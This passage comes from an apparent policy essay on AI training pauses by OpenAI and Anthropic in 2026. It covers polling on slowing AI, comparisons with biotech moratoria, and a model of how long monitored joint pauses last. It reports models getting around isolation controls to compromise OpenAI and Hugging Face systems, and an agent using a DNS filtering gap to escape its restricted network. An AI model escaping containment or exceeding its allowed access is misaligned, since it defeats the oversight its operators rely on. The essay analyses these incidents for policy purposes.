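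| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A break-in by its models and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new one | An agent's escape from a restricted network | A decision to raise standards, with no incident |
| What stopped | Two weeks of one kind of training, and the largest planned run for longer | Training, testing and tool use of the newest models | The first stage of training the next model |
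| Exit condition | Stronger security and more evidence of good behaviour | Confidence in additional safeguards | At least six weeks, longer if needed |
| Who could check | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, and perhaps evaluators working inside it |

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In early August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the policy committed OpenAI to pause development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

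OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run and many experiments with Astra were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It intended to involve outside organisations later, but for the time being the public had only OpenAI's word for what had stopped and whether it was safe to resume.

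Anthropic at first said that it did not need a similar pause because its safeguards prevented such behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also reported that all the leading companies had signed a letter about "pacing" AI, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training after an incident in a British government cybersecurity test.

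OpenAI's second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its restricted network. Citing OpenAI's account, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned to start a new one. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers continued as usual.

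OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). During the pause, the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Training resumed after 11 days.

The pause led to lasting changes. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November OpenAI's most advanced training had no live internet access, and that the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and then to release. This resembles the outcome at Asilomar, where containment rules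 replaced a moratorium, except that OpenAI wrote its own rules and can change them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced the third pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

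The delay is hard to check from outside. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Anthropic has begun to give roughly the access that employees have to independent evaluators, who may be able to confirm the delay.

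Even if Anthropic keeps its word, the pause may have little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had modelled six weeks without pretraining and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the company can make up most of the lost time.

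Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making models more capable. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group's model predicts that AI would fully automate that research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and become able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The estimates are very uncertain, and the group wants a much longer halt. The comparison is still useful because the 14-day wait appears to achieve more, even though it sounds like the smaller sacrifice.

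### What pollsters found and what the White House did

Americans have favoured slowing AI since 2023, by margins that depend on the question. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov told people about the open letter, and 69 percent said they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In a survey that month by Rethink Priorities, a research group, 51 percent supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it. In July the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72 percent preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up.

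Unlike these questions, one that Gallup asked in 2025 included a trade-off. Eighty percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This is stronger evidence of willingness to accept delays, although slower progress is easy to accept when the question doesn't specify which products will arrive late. Later that year, a Future of Life Institute survey found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built. That figure combines supporters of a moratorium with supporters of a ban.

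The longest comparable survey series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about "the increased use" of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. ChatGPT came into wide use during those years despite this concern, and daily experience of its benefits did not make Americans more relaxed about AI overall.

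The US administration moved unsteadily towards the companies' new caution in 2026, so a company deciding whether to pause could not count on the government to make its rivals pause too. In June the White House was backing another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, President Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax". Yet AI executives were due to meet him two weeks later, and Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He says a White House accord also recommended evaluators inside AI companies. Then on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

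### How AI differs from the biotechnology cases

| Restraint | Who could do the work | Money at stake at the start | Rivalry between states | Benefits already in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small, fast-growing field | Little | Little | None |
| Bird flu research, 2012 | A few specialised laboratories | Research grants | Little | None |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Little | Some | None, but embryo screening was a substitute |
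| GM crops in the EU, 1999 | A few seed companies | Large export sales | A trade dispute | Few that shoppers noticed |
| Leading AI models, 2026 | A handful of companies | Companies worth about a trillion dollars | The United States and China | Chatbots and coding tools |

AI seems well suited to voluntary restraint in one respect, since only a few companies can train the most powerful models and their leaders know one another. Amodei, for example, worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Training also needs thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to detect than a flask of altered bacteria. If having few companies were enough, AI companies should have found it easier than biologists did to arrange a joint pause.

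No joint pause had happened by the end of November 2026, and each company instead chose its own dates and conditions. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a pause with its rivals, although agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The rewards for carrying on are probably the main reason there was no joint pause. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium could have achieved a scientific first, whereas an AI company that falls behind may lose customers and investors, and its government may worry about losing to another country.

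Rivalry between states also gives each side a respectable reason to refuse a pause. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They conclude instead that the two countries should stop together.

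Reputation has the opposite effect. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract employees, and that other companies copy the practices when they lose recruits over them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Similarly, scientists' concern for their colleagues' good opinion helped to sustain the 1974 moratorium. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and thereby encourages its rivals to do both. The objection is fair, but it does not rule out a real influence on safety. Anthropic paused some training within weeks of OpenAI, which is what competition over reputation would produce, though Anthropic's own incidents could also explain its pause.

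### Whether existing AI would make people willing to wait

Supporters of a halt have argued since 2023 that people could enjoy the AI they already have. The open letter promised a long "AI summer" in which society would reap the rewards of existing systems and adapt to them. Scher and colleagues turned this idea into a draft treaty. They measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and sort runs into three groups:

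- Anyone could carry out a run of fewer than 10²² operations.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- The treaty would prohibit anything larger. Two models that companies released in 2025 had each used four or five times that amount.

Existing models could stay in service, so doctors and programmers would not lose tools they relied on. Europeans likewise kept their GM insulin and imported animal feed under the GM crop restrictions. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering reluctant countries access to AI computing for permitted uses. A country that broke the treaty could then lose that access, and in the repeated-game model the risk of losing such a benefit makes defection less attractive. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful future abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

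A useful AI model can create demand for a better one, whereas GM insulin gave its users no similar reason to want GM maize. OpenAI released Astra soon after the August pause, and Siddiqui reports that by 11 September the demand on its computers had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Those subscriptions help pay for the next model. Customers also learn what a model cannot yet do and can easily imagine one that does it.

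Each argument is plausible for different people. Existing AI may well satisfy voters who are already uneasy and would lose nothing under a halt. It is less likely to satisfy the companies, whose value depends on what investors expect them to build next. It may not satisfy patients either, if they hope stronger AI will find a cure in time. Amodei, who began as a biologist, says he went into AI because he thought it would be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. These people see the benefits of current systems as evidence of what they would give up under a halt.

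### How growing computing power shortens a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rival countries could defend an agreement to pause. Gan imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader.

If only the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes. In Gan's example, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. If the estimates are right, a country could pause alone for that long without losing its lead.

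If both countries pause development, the gap between their models stays the same. But both can keep installing chips, because these are also used to serve customers and run safety research. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country could catch up if it secretly resumed.

| Months since the joint pause began | Months a secret project would need to catch up |
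|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18.9 | 6.89 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

If one country secretly resumes work during a joint pause, the other has to discover the project and restart its own work in time. Gan calculates how much monitoring this takes, using illustrative values for what each outcome is worth to a country: 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for an open race, and 3.2 for making a secret advance that the other country doesn't answer in time.

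1. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would detect a secret project, in findings per month, and *w* the number of months in which a discovery still helps. The chance that the project escapes detection for that long is e^(−mw).
2. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if inspectors catch it. Cheating does not pay if

   2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

   which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.
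3. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month.
4. Dividing 0.383 by that maximum rate shows that the countries need at least 6.89 months to respond. The time available falls to 6.89 months after 18.9 months of pausing, and from then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

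If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start. The original limit would rise to 25.5 months if both sides did verified safety research during the pause.

The dates depend on invented values, and Gan presents them as an illustration. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced stage first. If only that final stage mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating. The model does not show that countries would cooperate when they could, because a race in which each expects the other to cheat remains possible throughout.

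The direction of the effect is more certain than the dates. Cleobury thought a moratorium could grow stronger with age for political reasons, but in Gan's model a physical effect works against this whenever the tools for breaking the moratorium keep improving. CRISPR similarly weakened the restraint on heritable gene editing by making a forbidden experiment cheaper.

This also complicates the case for keeping existing AI in use during a halt. Customers content with today's models would still pay for more chips to run them, and a government could secretly use those chips for training. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors track every new AI chip and monitor how its owners use it, which would make cheating easier to detect. Only a limit on the number of chips would stop the response time from shrinking, but that would also restrict the permitted services.
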